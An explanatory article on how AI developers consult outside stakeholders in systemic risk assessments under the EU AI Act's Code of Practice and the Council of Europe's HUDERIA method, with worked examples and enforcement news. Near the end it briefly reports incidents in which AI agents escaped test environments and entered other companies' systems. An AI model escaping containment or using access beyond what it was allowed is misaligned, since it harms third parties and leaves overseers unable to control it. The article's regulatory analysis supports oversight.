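# Stakeholder consultation in systemic risk assessment for large AI systems

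## What is systemic risk assessment, and who counts as a stakeholder?

In a systemic risk assessment, the developer of a very capable AI model works out what large-scale harm the model could cause, how likely and severe that harm would be, and whether to release the model. One source of information is stakeholder consultation, in which the developer asks people outside the company for facts or judgement that it may use but need not follow.

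Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models (models that can do a wide range of tasks, such as those behind popular chatbots) to assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and other experts appointed by the Commission, describes how a developer can meet that duty. Its Safety and Security chapter (the Code) dates from 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary.

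### What makes a risk systemic

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A systemic risk must meet three further conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies and users between the developer and the person harmed. For example, a single flaw in a model can reach a bank's help desk, a school's tutoring software and a hospital's records system if all three run on that model.

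Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that a computer performs. The Commission can also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can change the threshold. The threshold may already be too low, since the Code's chairs wrote in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they had drafted the Code for about 5 to 15 developers, and they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. Under the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, should engage with scientists, industry and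 civil society about the threshold.

Lawyers disagree about how clear the definition is. In an abstract on the Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy* page, Theodoros Karathanasis calls the terms "high-impact" and "significant impact" unclear. Carey (2025) goes further in *Regulating Uncertainty* and argues that the Act entrenches uncertainty it should have resolved. This matters for consultation because a narrow reading calls for a few specialists in weapons and computer security, while a broad one also includes teachers, patients, job applicants and voters.

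The people who negotiated the Code fought over the same point. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) recounts, that paper being one of several on the dispute, some wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. They compromised. Developers must consider five broad types of risk, which correspond to the five kinds of harm in the legal definition, but they must always assess four specified risks:

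- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model helps someone to cause an attack or accident with such materials;
- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

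These four risks hardly cover fundamental rights, except under manipulation. The Code mentions discrimination, damage to public mental health and concentration of power only as examples for developers to draw on when they look for further risks.

### The steps of a full assessment

A developer that has signed the Code completes a full assessment at least before it places a model on the market. It first lists harms that the model might cause, drawing on the five broad types of risk. It then examines their nature and sources: how fast the harm could unfold, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it comes from the model's abilities or from the setting in which people use it. It keeps the risks that qualify as systemic and always includes the four that the Code specifies. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.

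When compiling the list of risks, the developer has to take account of past incidents, relevant information from the AI Office, and "model-independent information", which is knowledge about a risk that isn't specific to one model. Suggested ways to gather this knowledge include expert interviews and community consultations. Outsiders can probably help most at this stage, because a risk left off the list gets no further study.

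The developer then analyzes the risks by gathering more information, testing the model, tracing how it could lead to harm, and estimating the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate may be a number or a label such as "moderate". A virologist might explain which laboratory step most amateurs fail at, and the developer could then build a test around that step. Independent testers usually run evaluations too.

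The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes as the explicit aim of the whole procedure. It compares its findings with measurable levels of model capability, called tiers, and leaves a margin for error. It has already defined these tiers in its Framework, the document that explains how it assesses and limits systemic risks across its models. The Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) notes that developers choose for themselves how much risk to accept, although they must choose in advance. Input from outsiders other than independent testers is optional at this stage, but the developer must disclose whether such input influences its decision.

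If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and restart the assessment from risk identification. This gives outsiders another chance to contribute at each step. The assessment continues after release through post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about the model's risks once people are using it. That information can come from user feedback, incident reports and conversations with affected people, and a serious enough finding triggers a new full assessment.

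### Who speaks, and with what authority

The Code uses the word "stakeholder" without defining it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) borrows a definition from an engineering standard, under which a stakeholder is anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in a system. This definition includes the developer's own engineers and lawyers. Consultation concerns a narrower group of people and bodies outside the developer who may be affected by a model or who know something relevant about its risks. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists end users, consumers, regulators, civil society organisations, research institutes, local community groups and trade associations, among others.

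Such lists group together people who do quite different jobs. The table separates five kinds of outside input and gives the developer's current obligations for each under the Act and the Code.

| Input | Who speaks | What they supply | Must the developer act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert advice | Specialists in a field such as virology, computer security or psychiatry | Facts, estimates, criticism of the developer's scenarios | No. It must take account of the information it gathers, but may reach a different conclusion |
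| Views of affected people | Those who may bear the harm, or groups that represent them | Experience of harm, knowledge of how people use the model, objections | No, on the same terms as expert advice |
| Public deliberation | Selected members of the public who receive information and discuss it first | A considered judgement about values and trade-offs | No, unless it has promised to |
| External evaluation | Qualified testers independent of the developer | Test results | It must normally arrange the tests and consider the results, but it makes the decision |
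| Contact with regulators | Officials, chiefly in the AI Office | Guidance, information about risks, requests for documents | Yes, where the law imposes a duty, such as notifying the Commission or reporting serious incidents |

Experts are usually not the people affected by a system, though they can be, as when a nurse advises on a hospital tool that she will have to use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers between rounds. Of its 272 experts, 211 gave a region, of whom 167 named North America or Europe and two named Africa. Such a panel can rank risks competently even if it includes almost nobody from places where the harm may occur.

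External evaluation differs from the other kinds because the testers examine the model itself. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, for instance, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four specified risks and ran them on 18 models. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they used each model's worst results instead of its average ones, and which of the two a developer should worry about is a judgement that no test can settle.

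Companies involve some of these groups more than others. Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems. Respondents said that typical end users had been involved in 58% of cases and the general public in 4%, although 28% said their system affected the public. Affected people who do not use the system had been involved in 11% of cases, although 32% of respondents said their system affected such people. Most respondents came from an online pool of research participants, so the findings reflect commercial AI work in general and may not apply to the few companies that build the largest models.

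### Three reasons to ask, and whom each one points to

Kallina and colleagues also read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies, to see why they recommend involving stakeholders. Twenty-six organisations hoped to shift decision-making power towards affected communities, and 26 wanted developers to understand the setting in which a system operates. Twenty-two wanted to anticipate risks better, 16 to increase public understanding and trust, and 15 to enable public scrutiny. A developer hopes to gain trust by consulting, but that aim gives little guidance on whom to ask. The other reasons rest on three arguments: outsiders know things the developer does not, people who bear a risk should have a say in it, and outsiders lack the developer's commercial interest in the assessment's outcome.

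If a developer consults stakeholders to gain knowledge, it should look for people who understand the parts of the risk that the developer understands least. The number of people consulted hardly matters, and one toxicologist with relevant knowledge may be more useful than a survey of a thousand people. Users also count as experts when the developer needs to learn how people use the model. But this reason for consulting people doesn't establish that anyone has a right to be heard, and a developer could satisfy it by hiring the toxicologist.

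The case for giving people a say rests on fairness, so it holds even when they know nothing the developer doesn't. It predates the AI debate. Fiorino, in *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, described affected publics demanding a role in technical decisions while administrators struggled to find one for them. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) applies the case to AI, arguing that the value choices involved belong in public debate because developers and regulators impose risks on other people's fundamental rights. The draft AI Act of the time gave stakeholders no right to be consulted. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) places the need for public input specifically in judging whether a risk is acceptable. The Code leaves wider outside input optional at that step.

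On this argument, the developer should ask affected people or, where a danger such as an engineered pandemic threatens everybody, a cross-section of the public. Experts are poor substitutes because, according to the research reviewed in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), they concentrate on scientific and technical risks, while the public gives priority to ethical and social ones. In response to the usual objection that laypeople cannot judge technical matters, *The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, proposes that residents decide on objectives, limits and acceptable risks, and that experts work within those decisions. This goes beyond consultation because it would give residents real power, and it is easier to picture for one city's cameras than for a model used worldwide.

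Developers also have a commercial interest in the result, which more knowledge does not remove. A developer that has spent heavily on a model loses money if it finds the risks unacceptable. Eight of the ten practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed saw possible conflicts between their organisation's commercial interests and what stakeholders might tell it, and one reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), only about 26% of registered voters and 15% of AI experts trusted technology companies to manage AI risks.

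Here the developer needs people who are independent of it. The Code defines independence for external evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. A paid adviser does not meet this definition, however expert. Outsiders also have their own interests. A rival company may want a delay, and a testing firm may want the next contract.

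Suppose a developer wants to know how its model affects teenagers who turn to it in distress. It would fill gaps in its knowledge by asking adolescent psychiatrists, crisis-line staff and some teenagers who have had such conversations, because a psychiatrist may never have seen what a distressed teenager types to a model. It would give a say to those who bear the risk by asking teenagers and parents more widely how many harmful replies they would tolerate for the sake of the help that other teenagers get. To guard against its own interest in a launch, it would want a university group it does not fund to test the model.

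Hardly anyone belongs on all of these lists. The psychiatrist on a retainer may know the most, but she is not independent. A parent whose child was harmed has a strong claim to be heard but may not know how common such harm is. The university testers are independent, but perhaps none of them has ever spoken to a distressed teenager. A developer that interviews the psychiatrist and announces that it has consulted stakeholders has met only the first of these needs, knowledge.

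## What does the EU Code of Practice ask developers to do, and how often?

A developer that signs the EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) must assess risks at certain points, arrange independent testing unless one of two exceptions applies, and report whether outside input influenced its decision to release a model. The Code mentions consultation in several places, but nearly always as an option or an example. It doesn't require developers to consult affected people or set how often they should, so a developer that interviews one psychiatrist and nobody else could probably still comply.

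### How much force each provision has

The Code sets out what signatories "will" do in a series of measures. The recitals before the measures list principles that signatories "recognise", which help with interpretation but contain no specific tasks. Within a measure, "methods such as" introduces options to choose from. The word "including" is stronger, because the glossary defines it as introducing the minimum that a term requires.

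| Provision | Outside input it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Recital (a) | Cooperating with, and taking into account, stakeholders likely to be affected by the model | Principle |
| Recital (e) | Engaging expert or lay representatives of civil society, academia and other groups to understand the model's effects | Principle |
| Measure 1.1(2)(d) | Describing in the Framework whether outside actors, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, and by what process | Duty to disclose |
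| Measure 3.1(7) | Expert interviews or panels | Option in a list of eight methods |
| Measure 3.1(8) | Interviews with laypeople, surveys, community consultations and other participatory research | Option in the same list |
| Measure 3.5(6) | "Frequent dialogues with affected stakeholders" after release | Example in a list of 11, which the developer must take into account |
| Measure 7.2(3) | Stating in the Model Report whether outside input informed the decision to proceed | Duty to disclose |
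| Measure 9.1(2) | Telling users and other third parties where they can report serious incidents | Duty, if such channels exist |
| Appendix 3.5 | Tests by independent external evaluators | Duty with two exceptions |

Consultation can enter an assessment before release mainly through Measure 3.1, which requires the developer to gather model-independent information about each systemic risk. Besides consultation, the measure lists six methods, all of which a developer can use without speaking to anyone outside the company: web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, incident databases and forecasts of general trends.

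The developer must arguably do more in some cases. The breadth and depth of the search have to be "appropriate" for the risk, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. Suppose a developer adds a memory feature that lets its chatbot recall months of conversation with a lonely teenager, and there is no literature on the feature yet and no incidents in any database. Interviews may then be the only way to learn how the feature affects people, and on this reading the developer would have to hold them.

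The argument is plausible, but a developer could use the glossary to answer it. An appropriate method can be a "best practice", meaning whatever developers of such models accept among themselves as the best method. If none of them consults communities, community consultation doesn't qualify. The Code requires a higher standard, the "state of the art" (the forefront of research, governance and technology), for testing models and for modelling and estimating risks. Measure 3.1 does not mention this standard, although according to recital (a), appropriate measures will often have to meet it.

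Information gathered under Measure 3.1, including any answers from consultation, has to inform the design of the model's tests, and the developer must take it into account when it models the risk, estimates it and decides whether it is acceptable. The developer may still disagree with what it heard, but consulting creates extra work and perhaps an awkward record. A developer that expects unwelcome answers from a community therefore has some reason to rely on the literature review instead.

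The wording is slightly firmer for monitoring after release. Post-market monitoring must "take into account" 11 example methods, including dialogue with affected people, so a developer should at least be able to explain why it rejected dialogue. Other examples include feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and research with universities or civil society. Several of these rely on people volunteering input, so they will miss anyone who doesn't know that a model affected them, such as a job applicant whose application an employer sorted with it. Dialogue is the example best suited to reaching such people because the developer can start it.

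The two disclosure duties are limited. A developer can comply with Measure 1.1(2)(d) by stating that nobody outside the company influences its decisions apart from external evaluators. Measure 7.2(3) requires a developer to report whether outside input informed its decision on a particular model. For external evaluators, the developer must report "whether and how" their input informed the decision.

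Both documents go to the AI Office. The developer publishes summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary of a Model Report need only describe the results and safeguards at a high level. A patients' group may therefore be unable to tell from public documents whether a developer spoke to any patients. The AI Office can find out, since developers must keep track of their processes and key decisions and provide this information on request.

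### External evaluation is a firmer duty

Appendix 3.5 requires tests by qualified evaluators who are independent of the developer, in addition to the developer's own tests. One exception covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model with regard to the risk in question. The earlier model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have passed a full assessment, and the developer must know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet further conditions:

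- it opens up no materially different way for the harm to occur;
- it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk;
- it has no other known difference that would materially raise the risk.

A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model might qualify. The developer must still identify the model's risks before claiming the exception, so outsiders can point out a missing risk at that stage.

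The other exception applies when a developer searches early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It may then proceed without them, but it must consider the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. In either case, the developer must justify the absence of external evaluators in its Model Report. Developers do not have to give a similar justification if they consulted no affected people.

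The developer must also give evaluators adequate access to the model, information, computing power and time. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of evaluators free access, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. People who take part in a consultation have no comparable rights, so the developer need not show them the model, give them time to prepare or tell them what it did with their advice.

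This difference arises partly because expertise is easier to specify than adequate consultation. An official can check whether a company found people with a relevant doctorate or three years' experience. It is much harder to specify which parents, patients or voters a developer would need to consult about a model with hundreds of millions of users. A detailed rule would therefore be difficult to write, but requiring developers to explain whom they consulted, and why, would avoid most of that difficulty.

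### A year of assessments

The Code's deadlines apply to assessments and reports. A hypothetical timeline helps show where consultation could fit. A developer launches its first model covered by the Code on 15 January, releases an upgrade on 15 April that materially changes the model's capabilities, and makes smaller capability changes over the summer.

| Date | What the developer must do | Where consultation could feed in |
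|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | Confirm its Framework | Setting the criteria for acceptable risk |
| Before 15 January | Complete a full assessment and prepare the Model Report | Listing risks, designing tests, judging whether the risks are acceptable |
| From 15 January | Monitor the model continuously | Dialogue with affected people, feedback, reports of incidents |
| Before 15 April | Complete a full assessment of the upgrade and update the Model Report | Finding risks that the upgrade creates or worsens |
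| By 15 October | Give the AI Office a six-month update, based on a full assessment | Learning how people have used the model since spring |
| By the next 15 January | Assess the Framework | Reviewing the risk criteria and the role of outside input |

The January dates are the latest possible deadlines. A developer must confirm its Framework by two weeks before launch or four weeks after notifying the Commission that its model falls under the systemic risk rules, whichever comes first. It normally supplies the Model Report by launch day. If the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay.

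The April upgrade is a deliberate change, so the developer has to finish the new assessment before customers receive the upgrade. This shortens the time available for consultation. If the tests take 20 business days, they must start by about mid-March, and any interviews meant to shape them must be finished by then. The developer would have to recruit participants in February, only weeks after the launch.

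The developer could also decide not to hold new interviews. A full assessment need not repeat earlier parts that are still appropriate to the risks, so the developer may reuse January's interviews in April and October. If the interviews were about grief, this is sensible when the upgrade makes the model better at mathematics, but it would be hard to defend if the upgrade gave the model a persuasive voice. The developer decides this itself, although the AI Office can question the decision afterwards.

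Without the April upgrade, the first six-month update would have been due by 15 July. The April update moves the date to October, because the Code requires an updated report at least every six months. This duty covers only models that are among the developer's most capable ones on the market, and a developer is exempt if any of the following applies:

- the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the tools or access it has are unchanged since the last report;
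- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk that the developer has identified.

In the example, the summer changes rule out the first exemption. If any of them had materially undermined the case for calling the risks acceptable, the developer would have had to update the report within a reasonable time of learning this, or before release if it made the change deliberately. The October update therefore covers the smaller changes that did not require their own update. If the developer planned to launch a stronger model on 1 November, it could skip the October update, but the stronger model would need its own full assessment before launch.

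For consultation, the first exemption matters most, because it depends on the model and ignores the people using it. Suppose the developer doesn't change the model after April, but thousands of schools adopt it as a counsellor for pupils. No update is due in October. The new use could still require an unscheduled update, because one of the Code's examples of a reason to update is a material change in how people use a model. But the developer has to notice the change and understand what it means, and talking regularly with school counsellors would be one way to do so.

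Serious incidents and near misses, including those involving another company's similar model, can also prompt an update at any time. New evidence that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate can do the same. Affected people might supply that evidence, though the Code gives them no formal power to start a reassessment.

The developer must assess its Framework 12 months after launch, or sooner if it has reason to think that the Framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed. It examines whether its procedures suit the risks over the next 12 months and whether it has followed them. The developer does not have to involve outsiders, but this is the natural time to ask whether its consultations have changed anything, because the Framework describes how outsiders influence its decisions.

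The Code calls for "frequent" dialogue with affected people, but its glossary doesn't define the word, so a developer could take it to mean every month or every year. The Code is more exact about reporting serious incidents. A developer has two days to send an initial report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

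### Consultation about the Code itself

The Code was written through a far more open process than it requires of developers. According to Innovation News Network's *EU finalises General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ahead of AI Act rollout*, 13 independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups.

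The consultation on the draft Code can't replace consultation by a developer. Participants commented on general rules, and the Code was finished in July 2025, before many of the models it now covers existed. A participant who argued for stronger protection against discrimination, for example, couldn't have told a developer how a model released in 2026 would treat her job application.

The EU also consults outsiders about how the AI Act works in practice. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that members of the AI Act Advisory Forum met in November and elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil society organisation. Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for their advice. Both subjects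 bear on systemic risk, but the forum meets with officials, and the Code does not require developers to consult it.

The drafters' compromise on fundamental rights affects who has a chance to be heard. A developer must always analyse the four specified risks, so it always has a reason to consult virologists and security researchers. But if it concludes that discrimination or another threat to rights isn't systemic, it has no duty to analyse that risk further. People who have experienced discrimination would have to give their views before the developer reaches that conclusion, and the developer chooses whether to ask them.

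Developers must still report a serious infringement of rights within 15 days. A developer could therefore leave a risk to rights out of its analysis in January and have to report such an infringement in June.

When a developer does treat a rights risk as systemic, the Code leaves more room for outside judgement. Developers must use capability tiers for the four specified risks, but for other risks they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. For example, although this is not among the Code's suggestions, a developer could agree with disability organisations on what rate of wrongful refusals would be unacceptable in a model that helps to process benefit claims.

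The Commission has since put more weight on rights than the Code's short list of specified risks does. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks when it described the large-scale harms that developers must address. This press statement doesn't amend the Code, but it suggests that a developer would be unwise to dismiss rights risks in a sentence.

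### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the other signatories are smaller firms, and the chapter matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, so probably well under 22 developers follow its measures. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counts 29 signatories and notes that Meta is absent. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers, aren't on the Commission's list either.

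A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that it does. The Commission has confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and says that signing reduces paperwork and gives more legal certainty. However, the Code states in its objectives that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

### What the Commission can enforce, and what it has asked so far

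The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

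The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. An implementing regulation sets out the procedure, including how the experts are selected and the technical means by which developers must give access to the model. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The experts would work for the regulator, so their tests are separate from those that a developer arranges under Appendix 3.5.

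These powers do little to support consultation. The Commission could hardly fine a developer just for holding no community meetings, since neither the Act nor the Code requires any. It could object that a risk assessment was inadequate, partly because it lacked outside knowledge. It can also fine a developer for giving incorrect or misleading answers to an information request. A developer that admits it consulted nobody may therefore be in a safer legal position than one that exaggerates its consultation.

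The AI Office used its powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in such matters, so the earlier date is probably right. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which the Safety and Security chapter is meant to help them meet.

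According to Mondaq, the safety requests covered security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave journalists in Lisbon a similar account in November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she describes testing by external experts as an obligation for very capable models, without mentioning the Code's exceptions. The AI Office was still analysing the companies' replies. Neither account mentions a question about affected people, although a developer that talks to them regularly could report those conversations in its answer on monitoring.

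By then the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and, as Uuk reports, how the companies had since changed their risk assessment.

Virkkunen told the journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. This is a practical reason to listen to outsiders, since a firm whose servers an agent has entered may know about it before the developer does. The duty to tell third parties about reporting channels is useful only if such firms can find the channel quickly.

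People can also go directly to the regulator. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. The Act gives those companies a formal right to complain that a developer has broken the rules, and a well-supported complaint can lead to an inquiry, according to Mondaq. This gives them more leverage than they would have if the developer only consulted them.

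The AI Office's guidance has so far concentrated on evidence other than stakeholder consultation. The European Commission sought participants for an expert workshop to help it work out how independent and qualified external evaluators must be. At a July 2026 meeting of the signatories' task force, which the AI Office chairs, officials explained how developers can analyse how a model is used after release to support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Usage data can show that many people discuss self-harm with a chatbot at night, but not what happened to them afterwards, and it reveals nothing about people who never used the model but were harmed by someone who did.

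The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study published in October, interprets Commitment 8, the part of the chapter on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It also compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist for developers. The study is about internal management, but it touches on outsiders because Commitment 8 lets a developer give oversight of its risk management to an independent council or board and use third-party auditors to check it. A developer could seat a patient advocate or a civil liberties lawyer on such a council. That would give an outsider continuing oversight of the whole process, which even frequent dialogue under Measure 3.5 does not provide.

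## What do other AI laws and standards ask for?

Outside the Code, only voluntary regimes describe consultation in any detail, while those that bind developers deal mainly with testing and disclosure. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, sets out the most detailed procedure in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026). HUDERIA is a method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Companies and public bodies can use all of it, part of it or none.

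### HUDERIA, step by step

HUDERIA begins with a risk analysis, in which a team describes the AI system and rates each possible harm by how serious and probable it is, how many people it would affect and for how long, and whether it could be reversed. The team then decides how much further work the risks justify. The next step, stakeholder engagement, is meant to improve the information for the full risk and impact assessment that follows. Engagement is optional even when the risks are serious. The last step is a plan for mitigating the harms.

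A hypothetical example can illustrate the five steps of the engagement process. A developer plans to add live speech translation to its general-purpose model and expects clinics in many countries to use the feature through medical apps.

The developer starts with a stakeholder analysis, in which it lists the people who may affect the system or be affected by it and compares their interests, rights and vulnerabilities. HUDERIA gives particular weight to people at disproportionate risk, people especially vulnerable to harm, and people with little influence over how the system works. Patients who speak less common languages fit all three descriptions, but the developer would probably have listed only the clinics if it had started from its sales forecast.

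The team members then ask how their education, income, background and employer affect their ability to notice harm, a step that HUDERIA calls positionality reflection. In this case, everyone on the team works in English, and nobody has needed an interpreter at a doctor's appointment.

The third step is to set objectives. HUDERIA says little about this step except that clear aims help people take part in an informed way. The team decides to find out how a translation error could go unnoticed during an appointment, because "hear from patients" would be too vague to plan a meeting around.

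The method depends on the participants' needs, the time and money available, and how hard it is to reach isolated people. An online survey in English would miss most of the patients at risk, so the developer arranges small meetings near three clinics, with human interpreters, and pays people for their time. HUDERIA offers five criteria for this step. Affected people should be able to participate meaningfully, nobody should face discrimination, and anyone who needs support to take part should get it. The developer should also regularly share information that people can understand and make specific people or units responsible for follow-up.

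Finally, the developer holds the meetings and documents them. At one meeting, an interpreter from a maternity clinic explains that patients often say yes to a doctor out of politeness or fear when they haven't understood the question. She says the software would just translate the yes, while she hears the hesitation and asks again.

### From the meeting to the risk register, and back

HUDERIA doesn't describe how to handle an individual remark like this one. However, its mitigation plan is a four-column table that a developer can adapt into a risk register, a running list of risks. The first four rows below correspond to those columns, and the last three are additions.

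| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Area of concern | Health; equal treatment of patients who speak less common languages |
| Risk | A patient receives treatment she has not understood because the model translates a polite "yes" as agreement |
| Result of assessment | Serious; could affect many clinics at once because several apps use the model; irreversible for some procedures; probability unknown |
| Mitigation approach | To be decided after testing |
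| Source | Interpreter, clinic meeting, 12 March (name stored separately) |
| Person responsible | Head of speech testing, by 2 April |
| Reply due | 16 April |

The developer can't estimate how often the problem occurs from one interpreter's experience, however long. So the head of speech testing writes mock appointments in which an actor playing the patient agrees without understanding. In most of them, the model passes on a confident yes.

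HUDERIA ranks four kinds of response from most to least preferred: avoid the harm, mitigate it, restore people to their earlier situation, or compensate them. The developer avoids part of the harm by prohibiting apps from using the feature to obtain consent to surgery. It mitigates the rest by adding a prompt reminding the doctor to have the patient repeat the instructions in her own words. It rejects the interpreter's other proposal, to keep the feature out of clinics altogether, because some clinics have no interpreter at night.

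The reply to the interpreter could read: "You told us that patients sometimes say yes when they have not understood. We tested this and found that our model hides the problem. Apps may no longer use it for consent to surgery, and doctors will see a reminder to check that patients understand. Clinics can still use the feature because some have no interpreter at night. We will look at this again in October. If we have misunderstood you, please tell us by 30 April."

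HUDERIA contains no explicit step for replying. The closest it comes is a criterion on sharing information and a suggestion to publish findings and action plans where appropriate. But the interpreter may not learn from a published plan which of her points the developer rejected, and she would have no obvious way to correct a mistake. For example, if the register had recorded her remark as a complaint about poor translation, the developer would have tested vocabulary and found nothing wrong.

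The October date is part of what HUDERIA calls iterative review, which is separate from the five engagement steps. HUDERIA sets no fixed interval for reviews, but the developer plans reassessments for each phase of the system's life until retirement and reviews more often where conditions change quickly. Reasons for a review include new data, a security flaw, a harmful event, a change in the law, or a change in people's behaviour.

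A developer of general-purpose models would have to adapt the procedure, because the risk analysis starts from a system's purpose and sector. Its examples include a surgical robot, a civil service recruitment tool and a charity's chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, and a general-purpose model may end up in all three settings. The developer could repeat the process for a few important uses, as in the clinic example, but it would have to choose them before it knew how people would use the model.

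The April 2026 edition also lacked the most practical material, including questions for ranking stakeholders and examples of methods. The Council of Europe has given its committee on new technologies until 31 December 2026 to complete guidance on stakeholder engagement, and the Council's *Meetings of the CDNET* page lists a plenary for 21 to 23 October. Companies' needs are still under study. The Council's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* reports that participants at a recent event discussed an online tool and an assessment of the private sector's needs.

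### The treaty behind HUDERIA

The Council of Europe opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires states to adopt measures for managing AI risks. Where appropriate, those measures must take account of stakeholders' perspectives, particularly those of people whose rights an AI system may affect. According to the treaty's explanatory report, this requirement covers various stakeholders, such as outside technical experts and civil society, and applies "depending on context, to the extent practicable and where appropriate".

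These qualifications leave states a lot of room. A developer can also consider a perspective without a conversation, for instance by reading a charity's report on failures of medical interpreting. A state could probably satisfy Article 16 without requiring developers to hold a single meeting. Article 19 deals with consultation more directly, but it concerns public debate, which governments should encourage, about important questions that AI raises. The explanatory report recommends including the general public, industry, academics, human rights institutions and civil society.

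The treaty binds states, and each state chooses how to deal with private companies. Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). This probably weakens the duty before a system is released.

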